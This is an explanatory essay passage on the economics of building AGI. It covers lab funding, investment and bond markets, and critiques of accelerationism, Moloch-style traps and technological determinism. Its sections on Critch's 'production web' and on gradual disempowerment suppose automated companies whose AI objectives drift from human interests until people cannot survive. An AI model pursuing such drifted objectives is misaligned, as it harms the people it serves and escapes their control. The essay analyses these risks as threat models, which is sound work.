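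By one estimate, a planner would have put 74% more companies to work on Covid vaccines in the first half of 2020. Most of that gap arose because vaccine makers capture too little of a vaccine's value, and a smaller part came from racing. Still, if AGI needs slow and uncertain research, a rush of money could delay it by rewarding companies for quick improvements to existing products.

Acemoglu worries about a different distortion, towards automation and away from tools that make workers more productive. Suppose a worker earns £30,000 a year but could earn only £25,500 elsewhere. That 15% drop is about the average loss when people lose their jobs. Replacing the worker with a machine that costs £28,000 a year saves the employer £2,000, but society loses £2,500 because it spends £28,000 to free up labour worth £25,500.

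Acemoglu estimates that such hidden costs cancel at least 7% of the benefit of automation technology. Let $n$ be the ratio of automation technology to technology that helps workers. If profit margins are the same for both, then

$$\frac{n_{\text{best}}}{n_{\text{market}}}=(1-\tau)^{\,e/(1-\delta e)}=0.93^{\,2.77}\approx 0.82$$

Here $\tau$ is the hidden cost, 0.07; $e$, which Acemoglu puts at 1.69, measures how easily the two technologies' inputs replace each other; and $\delta$, about 0.23, measures how much past progress in a field makes further progress there easier. The best ratio is therefore 18% below the market's. The welfare loss is only about 1%, or 0.2% if the hidden cost is half as large. These estimates use patents from before 2016, so they describe industrial robots better than language models.

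Acemoglu also mentions a cause of distortion that has little to do with prices. Many AI researchers see matching human performance as the most exciting goal in their field and pursue it partly for prestige.

### Who paid for the first AGI laboratories?

The first companies to pursue AGI started long before they had anything to sell. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Their early backers included the technology billionaires Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, although it had no significant product.

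Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors pledged $1 billion but gave about $130 million. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until 2020. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who had spent years funding research on the dangers of AI, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million.

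Profit-seeking companies supplied much of what these laboratories needed, though often for other reasons. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. They tested it mainly on translation. OpenAI used it in its first GPT model the next year. Google probably had little idea how valuable the transformer would become, since a company that knew would hardly have published it for future rivals to use. But it may have accepted that risk because good researchers want to publish.

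The chips have a similar history. Nvidia developed its graphics processors for video games, and the gamers who paid for them weren't seeking AI. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two of its gaming cards to train a neural network that recognized objects in photographs far better than its rivals, and interest in neural networks grew rapidly.

But donations could not cover the billions of dollars that OpenAI's leaders concluded they would need for computing. In 2019 they set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft put in $1 billion, the first part of a commitment that grew to about $13 billion. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, commercial money far exceeded all that donors had given.

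OpenAI passed the obstacle test because, when donations ran short, its leaders changed its legal form and found another source of money for the same goal. But the goal was the leaders' and not the market's, just as the shippers were the ones with a goal when a storm closed the harbour.

Investors as a group have behaved differently. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that followed rules drawn from human specialists, and on specialized computers to run them. When the market for those computers collapsed in 1987, most investors moved their money elsewhere instead of looking for another route to machine intelligence, which suggests that they were not committed to building AGI. Research on neural networks continued largely in universities, with public grants.

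It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had founded a laboratory to build AGI. Google already used language models for search and translation, and other companies might have reached the same systems later. How likely that is depends on how often people make the same invention independently. Acemoglu's model gives one reason to think founders matter less in the long run. If $\delta e$ is above 1, a field with a head start can permanently attract all the research, but if it is below 1, the mix of technologies returns to the same balance wherever it starts. The estimate for automation is about 0.4, which would make the founders' influence temporary. But the model has only two technologies and treats researchers' motives as fixed, so it is weak evidence about a field that a few ambitious people may have transformed.

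### What are buyers and investors paying for?

The major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion in 2025 to chips, power and specialized labour, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). Wachter and Wachter (2026), who count a different set of firms and expenses in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about twice that for 2026. They argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

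Sales are growing quickly but are much smaller than the investment. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic reported an annualized $14 billion in February 2026, including more than $2.5 billion from its programming tool, Claude Code. Comparing these revenues directly with the $380 billion would be unfair, because the technology companies also use their data centres for older services. Even so, most of the investment is for customers the companies hope to gain later.

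The wider economy has not changed much so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports. The gain is about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Not all customers want the most capable model. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36…*, from November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Ember 36 on its intelligence index and Meta's Muse Wonder 44. Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, also published by Artificial Analysis that November, gave Anthropic's model a score of 65. A shop that wants to sort customer emails may gain nothing from the higher score, and companies compete for its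 business by cutting prices.

A programmer who pays for Claude Code doesn't need it to understand medieval law. But AI developers have found that training on many subjects makes models better at particular ones, so customers who want help with one job may fund a general system. Profit therefore pays for much of today's work on AGI, even where customers have no interest in it. If narrow systems became better and cheaper for most jobs, customers would buy those instead.

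### Do interest rates reflect expectations of AGI?

Investors might be paying for AI because they expect AGI, and interest rates offer one way to check. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Adding an annual risk of extinction $h$ to the Ramsey rule gives

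$$r=\rho+h+\sigma g$$

With $\sigma$ at 1.5, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would add 42 percentage points to the interest rate. A 5% annual risk of extinction would add about 5 points.

Real interest rates (rates after inflation) have been far lower than that. Thirty-year inflation-protected American bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year above inflation in 2025. Rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote the online post that became their paper, and they concluded from this that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

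Their theory has some support from ordinary times. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real interest rates tend to come before faster growth, and forecasts from 89 countries show a similar link. But none of these countries has grown by close to 30% a year, and overlapping periods in the data make the evidence weaker than it looks.

Low rates are also compatible with a substantial chance of AGI. Suppose investors think there is a one-in-five chance that money will be worthless to them in thirty years, because they will be dead or have everything they want. They would pay a fifth less for a thirty-year bond, which would raise its yield by only about 0.75 percentage points. Central banks and government borrowing can easily move yields by that much.

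To get around this problem, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

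The simple theory predicts the opposite for good news about AI. Taken at face value, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is easy to reconcile with forecasters having just concluded that AGI was closer.

One possible answer is that the people who buy safe bonds will not be the ones who get rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In that paper's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI have good reason to save, however fast the economy grows. In an earlier model in Maresca (2025), rates instead rise well before any breakthrough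 because households compete to build up wealth in advance. Whether AGI raises or lowers interest rates seems to depend on who owns what and why they save.

Howard Kung and colleagues discuss the puzzle in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* and propose that AI-driven growth would improve the American government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Brainard (2025) describes an opposing force in *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy*, arguing that AI companies need so much capital that they raise the cost of finance for everyone else. Rates could therefore rise because of data centres that companies are building now, even if nobody expected AGI.

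The bond market appears to react to AI, but economists can't yet tell what its investors expect. Investment figures suggest more optimism. Andrews and Farboodi report that, in Wachter and Wachter's model, the technology companies' spending implies high expected growth, with great uncertainty. But many of the people who finance this spending don't need a view about AGI. A company that rents out a data centre, for example, earns the same rent whether its tenant is trying to build AGI or helping accountants with spreadsheets.

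## Is capitalism a form of intelligence that is building its successor?

Many people who pay for AI have no interest in AGI. Accelerationists, who think that technological and capitalist development propels itself, expect progress towards AGI to continue regardless of what customers want. They disagree about whether to welcome it. Nick Land expects capitalism to leave humanity behind. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, think that physics favours the growth of intelligence and that people should help it along. Marc Andreessen promises that the system "works for us".

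### Land's argument

Land writes more like a prophet than an economist, but the argument in Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* and related writings has roughly four steps:

1. Commerce and industry feed each other in a loop that speeds up by itself.
2. People started the loop as a means to their own ends, but its growth has become its only end.
3. Competition within the loop favours intelligence, so intelligence keeps increasing.
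4. A process that increases intelligence for its own sake is an artificial intelligence, so capitalism and AI are the same thing.

The loop has a historical example in eighteenth-century Britain, where mine owners used steam engines to pump water out of coal mines. The pumping made coal cheaper, which lowered the price of iron and then of engines, so owners could drain more mines. Engineers call this positive feedback, because a change causes more change in the same direction. Land contrasts it with the negative feedback of a thermostat, which counteracts changes.

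This contrast counts against the idea that capitalism has a goal. A thermostat keeps to its target by correcting errors, while positive feedback makes errors bigger. Between 1929 and 1933, American firms losing sales laid off workers, who then bought less, so sales fell further. Output dropped by more than a quarter. The same kind of loop, working in the opposite direction, had produced the boom of the 1920s.

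Land calls goal-like behaviour without a mind "teleoplexy". *Trying to explain teleoplexy and retrocausality* describes it as feedback that moves a system towards some state and keeps it heading there when something interferes. That is a sensible definition, and a tree that grows a new trunk would meet it. But recovering from interference takes negative feedback. Positive feedback makes a microphone howl when it picks up its own loudspeaker, but it doesn't restore the howl after someone moves the microphone away.

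Land's blog post *Against Orthogonality* defends the idea that means become ends. The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had pointed out that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources, efficiency and their own survival. Land thinks these means are the only real ends. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's claim that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy", or overgrowth, "of an instrumental value".

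This argument has some merit, because the origin of a goal does not determine what the goal is now. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because loved children were more likely to survive. But parents don't love their children as a way of spreading their genes, and many love adopted children just as much. Pollack adds that if nature has no higher purposes, people are free to choose any goals they like, including ordinary human ones.

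Land also expects a machine devoted to its own intelligence to outcompete any machine with other goals, but the turnpike theorem suggests otherwise. Until the last harvest, the manager who wanted only timber ran the estate exactly like one who wanted growth. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could likewise improve itself for a thousand years before making any, and in the meantime it would compete just as well as one devoted to its own intelligence.

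The claim that markets favour intelligence fails the naming test. Land's fullest definition of teleoplexy, which Diffractions Collective quotes, ties it to complexity, connectivity, efficiency, intelligence and the dissipation of energy, among other things. These do not always rise together. An LED bulb gives as much light as an old filament bulb for about a seventh of the electricity, so it is more efficient but dissipates less energy. A shop that picks a cheap AI model to sort its emails gives up intelligence for efficiency. With so many quantities on the list, almost any change in a market would raise one of them.

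Land argues mainly by analogy that capitalism and AI are the same thing. In the 2014 talk, Land compared markets with self-organizing machines, such as Stuart Kauffman's randomly wired circuits and groups of simple robots whose combined behaviour nobody programmed. Markets and these machines both produce order without a designer, but freezing water vapour does too, so sharing this property does not show that two things are the same.

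In the *Introduction*, Land writes that anything able to keep feeding acceleration must "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". He uses this to dismiss left-wing writers such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who wanted to speed up technology without capitalism. By this definition, the Manhattan Project was capital, although a government paid for it and it sold nothing. The definition makes the claim that capital drives technology impossible to refute, but it also means the claim is no longer about markets.

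Land also wrote that "Capital is essentially capitals, at war", a line quoted in 421's *Nick Land*. This describes selection among rival firms quite well, but competing firms do not form one mind with one plan. Tuomas (2022), in *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, traces Land's view of capital to Kant and to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and finds contradictions in the result. Capitalism can keep accelerating only while its environment allows it, and Tuomas also criticizes the idea that it is heading for a technological singularity, partly because of the threat of climate change.

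Land also thinks events now move so fast that institutions no longer have time to decide anything. That could be true even if capitalism has no goal. Philosophy can't settle the question, because it is about how quickly governments and companies can act.

### Does physics favour intelligence?

E/acc's best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos". Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, introduces him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google X and then founded the computing company Extropic. The movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) goes roughly like this:

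1. Physics makes it overwhelmingly likely that matter will arrange itself to capture more useful energy and disperse it.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all arrangements of this kind, and smarter ones do it better.
3. They improve fastest when there is plenty of variety and competition.
4. No central authority can understand such a complex system well enough to steer it.
5. People should therefore speed the process up.

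The physics comes from Jeremy England, who called his idea "dissipative adaptation". England built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s, extending work by Christopher Jarzynski. Consider a collection of molecules that some outside force keeps disturbing, in surroundings at a steady temperature $T$. If the molecules follow a particular path and release heat $Q$ on the way, then

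$$\frac{P(\text{path})}{P(\text{reverse path})}=e^{Q/kT}$$

where $k$ is a constant of nature and the reverse path assumes that the outside force also runs backwards. A path that releases heat of $10\,kT$, which is tiny by everyday standards, is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. This is why a cup that falls and shatters never reassembles itself and jumps back onto the table.

The equation compares a change with its own reverse, so it does not reveal how likely anyone is to knock the cup off the table. To learn which of two changes is more likely, England had to combine two such comparisons. Suppose the molecules start in arrangement A and can end up in B or C. If every path to B releases about the same heat $Q_B$, and every path to C about $Q_C$, then

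$$\frac{P(A\to B)}{P(A\to C)}\approx\frac{P(B\to A)}{P(C\to A)}\times e^{(Q_B-Q_C)/kT}$$

The last factor, which e/acc's argument relies on, favours the arrangement that releases more heat on the way, but the first factor can outweigh it. Suppose the paths to B release $12\,kT$ and the paths to C release $10\,kT$. The heat factor favours B by about 7 to 1. But if going back from B is a hundred times less likely than going back from C, C is about 14 times as likely as B.

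The equation also includes only the heat that the molecules release while they are changing. A landslide releases a great deal of heat but leaves an inert pile of rocks. So even when the heat factor outweighs the others, the result need not be something that keeps capturing energy, as a living thing does.

England hypothesized that matter under a steady driving force might sometimes come to look adapted to that force. The hypothesis has some support from simulations he and Jordan Horowitz published in 2017, in which some random networks of chemical reactions settled into states that drew unusually strongly on their energy source. But in 2021 England and colleagues reported that small flapping robots tended to settle into orderly patterns in which their own flapping jostled them least. Jostling is not the same as energy use, but neither result establishes a law that matter always comes to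 draw more energy.

Intelligence does not appear in the equations, and it is a poor guide to how much energy something disperses. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an electric kettle uses up to 3,000. A forest fire disperses the energy in a forest far faster than foresters could. Chip designers try to make chips do more calculation while producing less heat. Physics allows intelligent life, but no theorem implies that the universe tends toward it.

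### Variety and Fisher's theorem

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* next appeals to Fisher's theorem, which implies that selection works faster when fitness varies more. *Notes* concludes that regulation slows progress by reducing variety.

Trying different approaches is valuable, as the search for Covid vaccines showed. In 2020 companies worked on several designs at once. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021, while BioNTech and Moderna succeeded with messenger RNA, which no company had previously used in an approved vaccine. An official who had chosen one design in advance might well have chosen one that failed.

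But these companies also had to run large trials before they could sell anything. Trial rules reduced the variety of vaccines that reached the public by removing the ones that didn't work or weren't safe. Fisher's theorem doesn't distinguish between useful and harmful ways of becoming more common, so it can't show that removing those vaccines was a mistake. It also doesn't explain where new variety comes from. Governments can increase variety, for example by funding research that companies consider too risky.

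Variety also helps only if the survivors can learn from the failures. If a hundred restaurants each try a new recipe and one of them closes, the other ninety-nine benefit from its mistake. Now suppose that a hundred laboratories each run an experiment with a 1% chance of killing everybody. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

and nobody is left to learn from it. The theorem describes how a population changes while it exists, so it gives no reason to run risks that could end it.

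The *Notes* suggest applying variety to government, with many small states that have different rules and compete for members. By the same reasoning, it would be useful for some countries to regulate AI strictly and others lightly, as long as the risks stayed within their borders.

### Does Hayek's argument rule out regulation?

The *Notes* extend Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge into a case against steering technology. They argue that information gets distorted on its way up a hierarchy and that officials rely on simple models of chaotic systems. They also argue that even a government that could see everything would fail if it had to express what it saw in terms people could understand.

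These are good reasons to expect a detailed plan for AI to fail. No ministry could say which companies should train which models for which customers over the next ten years. But most regulation doesn't require that kind of knowledge. A city can ban lead pipes without knowing what each plumber will use instead. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself accepted that a government could ban certain poisons and limit working hours without undermining competition.

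The appeal to complexity also applies to inaction. If nobody can predict how regulation will affect a chaotic system, nobody can predict that leaving it alone will turn out well. Yet the *Notes* recommend faith in the process and expect it to approach a definite end, the "technocapital singularity". Hayek, by contrast, thought competition was worthwhile because nobody knew where it would lead.

Market economies also involve a great deal of planning inside firms, as Simon's visitor from Mars would notice. *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023) makes this point against Andreessen, who relies on the same idea of Hayek's. At the leading AI developers, for example, managers decide how to divide enormous amounts of computing power between research projects, usually without an auction.

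### Andreessen's machine

Andreessen borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but gave it a happier ending. His argument has four main steps:

1. Technology creates growth, which pays for more technology, in a spiral that never ends.
2. Nearly all the benefit goes to the public, because innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create.
3. People will always have work, because of comparative advantage.
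4. Slowing AI down therefore costs lives and is "a form of murder".

The manifesto contains evidence that the spiral can stop. In 1973, President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear power plants by 2000, and Andreessen complains that the United States never built them. The country had about a hundred in 2000. Andreessen also defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, which would be unnecessary if technology propelled itself.

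Nordhaus's 2% figure measures how innovators and their customers divided the gains, and leaves out harm to everyone else. It is also an average over past inventions, so it is weak evidence about a new one with unusual dangers.

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. It offers workers less protection than Andreessen suggests. Suppose that a machine costs £1 an hour to run and writes ten letters an hour, while a person writes one. An employer who could rent as many machines as it liked would pay the person at most 10p an hour. The person would still have a comparative advantage in something, but couldn't live on that wage. Andreessen replies that human wants are infinite, but that may keep up the demand for letters without raising the price of those written by people.

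Delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths, but so can releasing a harmful one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence of its safety. The drug went on sale in dozens of other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The manifesto counts only the harm that a delay causes, but to judge a delay we also have to count the harm it prevents.

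Andreessen names Hayek and Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The political scientist Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, finds Hayek an odd choice. Hayek mocked the "religion of the engineers" he saw in the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who wanted scientists to direct society. Farrell thinks Andreessen has revived that religion with the market in place of the state. In both versions, a small elite knows where history is going and treats its opponents as enemies of progress.

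A resemblance to a religion doesn't make a theory false, and Farrell accepts that Hayek also gave rich elites an important role in guiding progress. Farrell's argument about politics is stronger. In his 2024 American Affairs essay *No Exit Opportunities*, he argues that free markets need a state strong enough to enforce rules and constrained enough not to abuse its power. The founder of Silk Road, an online drug market, hoped that voluntary trade could replace government, but he tried to hire a hit man when a seller threatened to expose other users. If markets depend on laws and courts, political decisions about technology aren't interference from outside the system.

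The essay also points out that Andreessen leaves out part of Land's version, in which the machine eventually destroys human individuality and perhaps the human race. Andreessen and Land agree about the spiral but disagree about whom it serves, which suggests that the spiral alone does not settle that question.

### Should we help the universe?

The *Notes* say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied there with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil.

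The story's criticism is unkind but fair. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone don't establish what people ought to do. Gravity makes people fall, but builders still put railings on balconies. Even if physics did favour societies that use more energy, we would need a separate reason to think those societies better.

Useful energy will also run down whether or not people build AGI, so it is unclear what their help would add. And if physics makes some future overwhelmingly likely, a movement to promote it should make little difference.

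A commenter in *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)* suggests that the mistake might arise when people notice that the things they value, such as cities, medicine and science, tend to use a lot of energy, and start to treat energy use as a convenient measure of those things. Eventually they forget that it was only a measure, and they favor it over what they originally valued when the two conflict.

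Land makes a similar argument about survival instead of energy. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani accuses Land of treating whatever survives as if it deserved to. Negarestani adds that people partly create the environments in which selection happens. The rules phasing out CFCs, for example, changed which products sold well, but neither the old sales nor the new ones showed which rules were right.

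Accelerationists could drop the appeal to the universe and say that a future with much more intelligence would be better. That is a respectable moral position, but they would have to argue for it and explain why more intelligence would be worth having if, say, nobody in that future were happy.

### Traps that nobody designed

Even if markets have no goal, they sometimes produce results that nearly everyone dislikes. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote an influential explanation of this while reading one of Land's essays. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) blames "multipolar traps", in which competitors gain an advantage by sacrificing something valuable, until everyone has sacrificed it.

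One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none makes a profit. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, no farm makes a profit.

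Moloch is an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children, and the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for modern industrial society. Alexander does not believe in a literal demon. In a passage that *Moloch's bargain* reproduces, he writes that picturing the system as a being with a will shows clearly how little it resembles one. Nobody on the lake wants dirty water, and no hidden purpose keeps it dirty. If the farms merged into one company, it would switch on every filter.

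Alexander thinks spare resources, physical limits and coordination are the main things that keep such traps from taking over everything. A farmer with plenty of money can afford a filter, for example, and an employer can't work people 24 hours a day because they have to sleep. Alexander fears technology will weaken all three. Machines don't sleep, so a company that replaced its workers with them would no longer face that limit.

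*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves a great deal if they are only 95% selfish. In Alexander's lake example, that change alone would not keep the filters on. Suppose a farmer values a dollar of other people's money at 5 cents. Switching off the filter saves the farmer $299 and costs the others $999, which the farmer counts as about $50. The farmer would leave the filter on only if he valued each dollar of theirs at about 30 cents or more.

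A little public spirit can achieve more if the farmers use it to set up rules. If each paid $5 a month, they could hire an inspector for $5,000. A reliable fine of $400 would then make cheating unprofitable even for a completely selfish farmer. Real fisheries, cities and professions often make arrangements like this. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if these traps were as powerful as they look, the world would contain far fewer good things than it does.

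### When changing one company isn't enough

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes patterns like these more generally. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out no matter who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can even be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

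Critch then tells several versions of a story about the end of humanity. In one, companies automate their managers first, and the software later automates the engineers. In another, the engineers are automated first. Banks may fail to keep up with the automated companies or become automated themselves. In every version, companies that automate less fall behind, and a "production web" of automated companies comes to trade mostly with itself. It keeps using up land, water and oxygen until people can't survive.

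If the story is right, fixing one company would not prevent the disaster, because a competitor would take its place. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual systems safe. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, argues in a comment (as tkgilbert) that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, can explain such failures better than the choices of particular firms.

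Critch avoids calling these processes agents, and the obstacle test supports that choice. The friends reach the restaurant because each wants dinner, while each company in the production web automates because it would lose money otherwise. If every country where the companies could operate taxed automation heavily enough, they would no longer have that reason to automate, and none would gain by restoring the old pace. The story depends on governments being unable to do this. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones and then relax their own.

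The story also depends on companies no longer serving their owners. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, it would pay them dividends and avoid killing them, since they presumably want to stay alive. Critch assumes that the systems' real objectives are opaque and drift away from human interests. But even perfectly obedient systems would not prevent the disaster if the damage each company did fell on everyone. The shareholders of one company might profit from using up a little of the world's water, just as each fish farmer profits from switching off a filter.

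### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why such a drift might begin. Economies now serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumers account for nearly 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its income goes to workers. To make money, a company usually has to sell something people like and employ people to make it. Governments likewise need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars.

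If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would need people less. Workers could no longer gain much by striking. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could bring them further profits. All this could happen without anyone seizing power or AI systems plotting against anyone.

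The shift could start before the machines are ready. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that if people expect AI to replace translators, for instance, fewer students will train as translators and fewer companies will train them. The resulting shortage would make companies more eager to use AI.

Who owns the machines matters a great deal. If ordinary people owned most of the capital, or governments shared out its income, consumers could still decide what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain rich, but they worry that AI systems would make more and more of the decisions. A wealthy person with a good financial adviser is in a similar position today, which is harmless as long as the client can recognize bad advice and find another adviser.

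Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although many movements have resisted new technologies or changed how people used them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

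The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their wealth to weaken the opposition. Past resistance is also limited reassurance, since nineteenth-century workers could win shorter hours largely because factory owners needed them. But Jedlička expects much of the conflict to come before or during the spread of AI, when people would still have that kind of power. Together, the two arguments suggest that protests, strikes and elections would be most effective before companies and governments stopped depending on people.

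### Profits that pay for research

Accelerationists are right that AI companies can use the money they earn from AI to improve it. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments help the companies buy more chips and hire more researchers. The models can also do some of the research. Kulveit and colleagues add that investors have reason to prefer such businesses, because a company can copy an AI system far more quickly than it can train a person.

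Whether this loop grows depends on how much money each round of research brings back. Suppose a company spends £1 billion on research this year, and next year the resulting models bring in £3 billion and cost £1.8 billion to run. That leaves £1.2 billion for the next round. If the same ratios hold every year, research spending grows by 20% a year and is about six times as large after ten years. Now suppose cheaper rivals force the company to cut its prices, so that each round brings in 10% less. The first round then brings in £2.7 billion, which leaves £900 million for the next, and after ten years research spending has fallen by about two thirds.

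Companies don't have to wait for profits if investors will fund them, and investors have recently paid for far more AI than customers have. The loop therefore depends partly on what people believe. Jedlička compares beliefs about technology to a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which can make the bank fail. Investors who expect AGI soon will pay for research that brings it closer, but if they lose confidence, the funding can stop, as it did when the market for expert-system computers collapsed in 1987.

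Governments can change how profitable AI research is without planning the research themselves. For example, a law could make developers pay for any harm their systems cause. This would reduce the profit from dangerous products but not from safe ones, and companies could still try many different designs. It would work less well for disasters too large for any company to pay for, so governments would have to set limits in advance for those.

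## Will AGI be built whatever anyone decides?

Laws that make risky research less profitable would achieve little if AGI were coming anyway. Technological determinists think that physics and incentives largely settle which technologies appear and in what order. Their view doesn't depend on Land's idea that capitalism has a goal of its own.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this view to AI. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

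1. New technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, someone soon takes the next step, and often several people take it independently.
3. Societies that have never met develop much the same technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. People can delay a technology, but they cannot forgo one that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute.
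5. Machines that can do whole jobs would offer such advantages, so someone will build them.

Some determinists compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers may slow the water, but it eventually reaches the valley floor. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a more moderate determinist, points out that much water stays in lakes and glaciers, that some ice has been frozen for over a million years, and that the Jordan never reaches the ocean.

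### How often do people invent the same thing?

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium with electricity. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers describing a telephone. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know them in advance.

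The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. According to the historian of science John Hedley Brooke, the reasoning is that scientists worry about being first because they know others are close behind. Many discoveries would therefore have had a second discoverer if the first had been slower. This is plausible but hard to check, because researchers who drop a project after losing a race leave few traces. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a passage in which Merton called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

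To measure how common simultaneous discovery is, someone has to count the discoveries that had only one discoverer as well as the famous coincidences. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Among protein structures biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer. Among American patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

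These numbers give a rough idea of what would happen if a discoverer had never been born. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that someone else finds the idea:

| Chance per year | Still unknown after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

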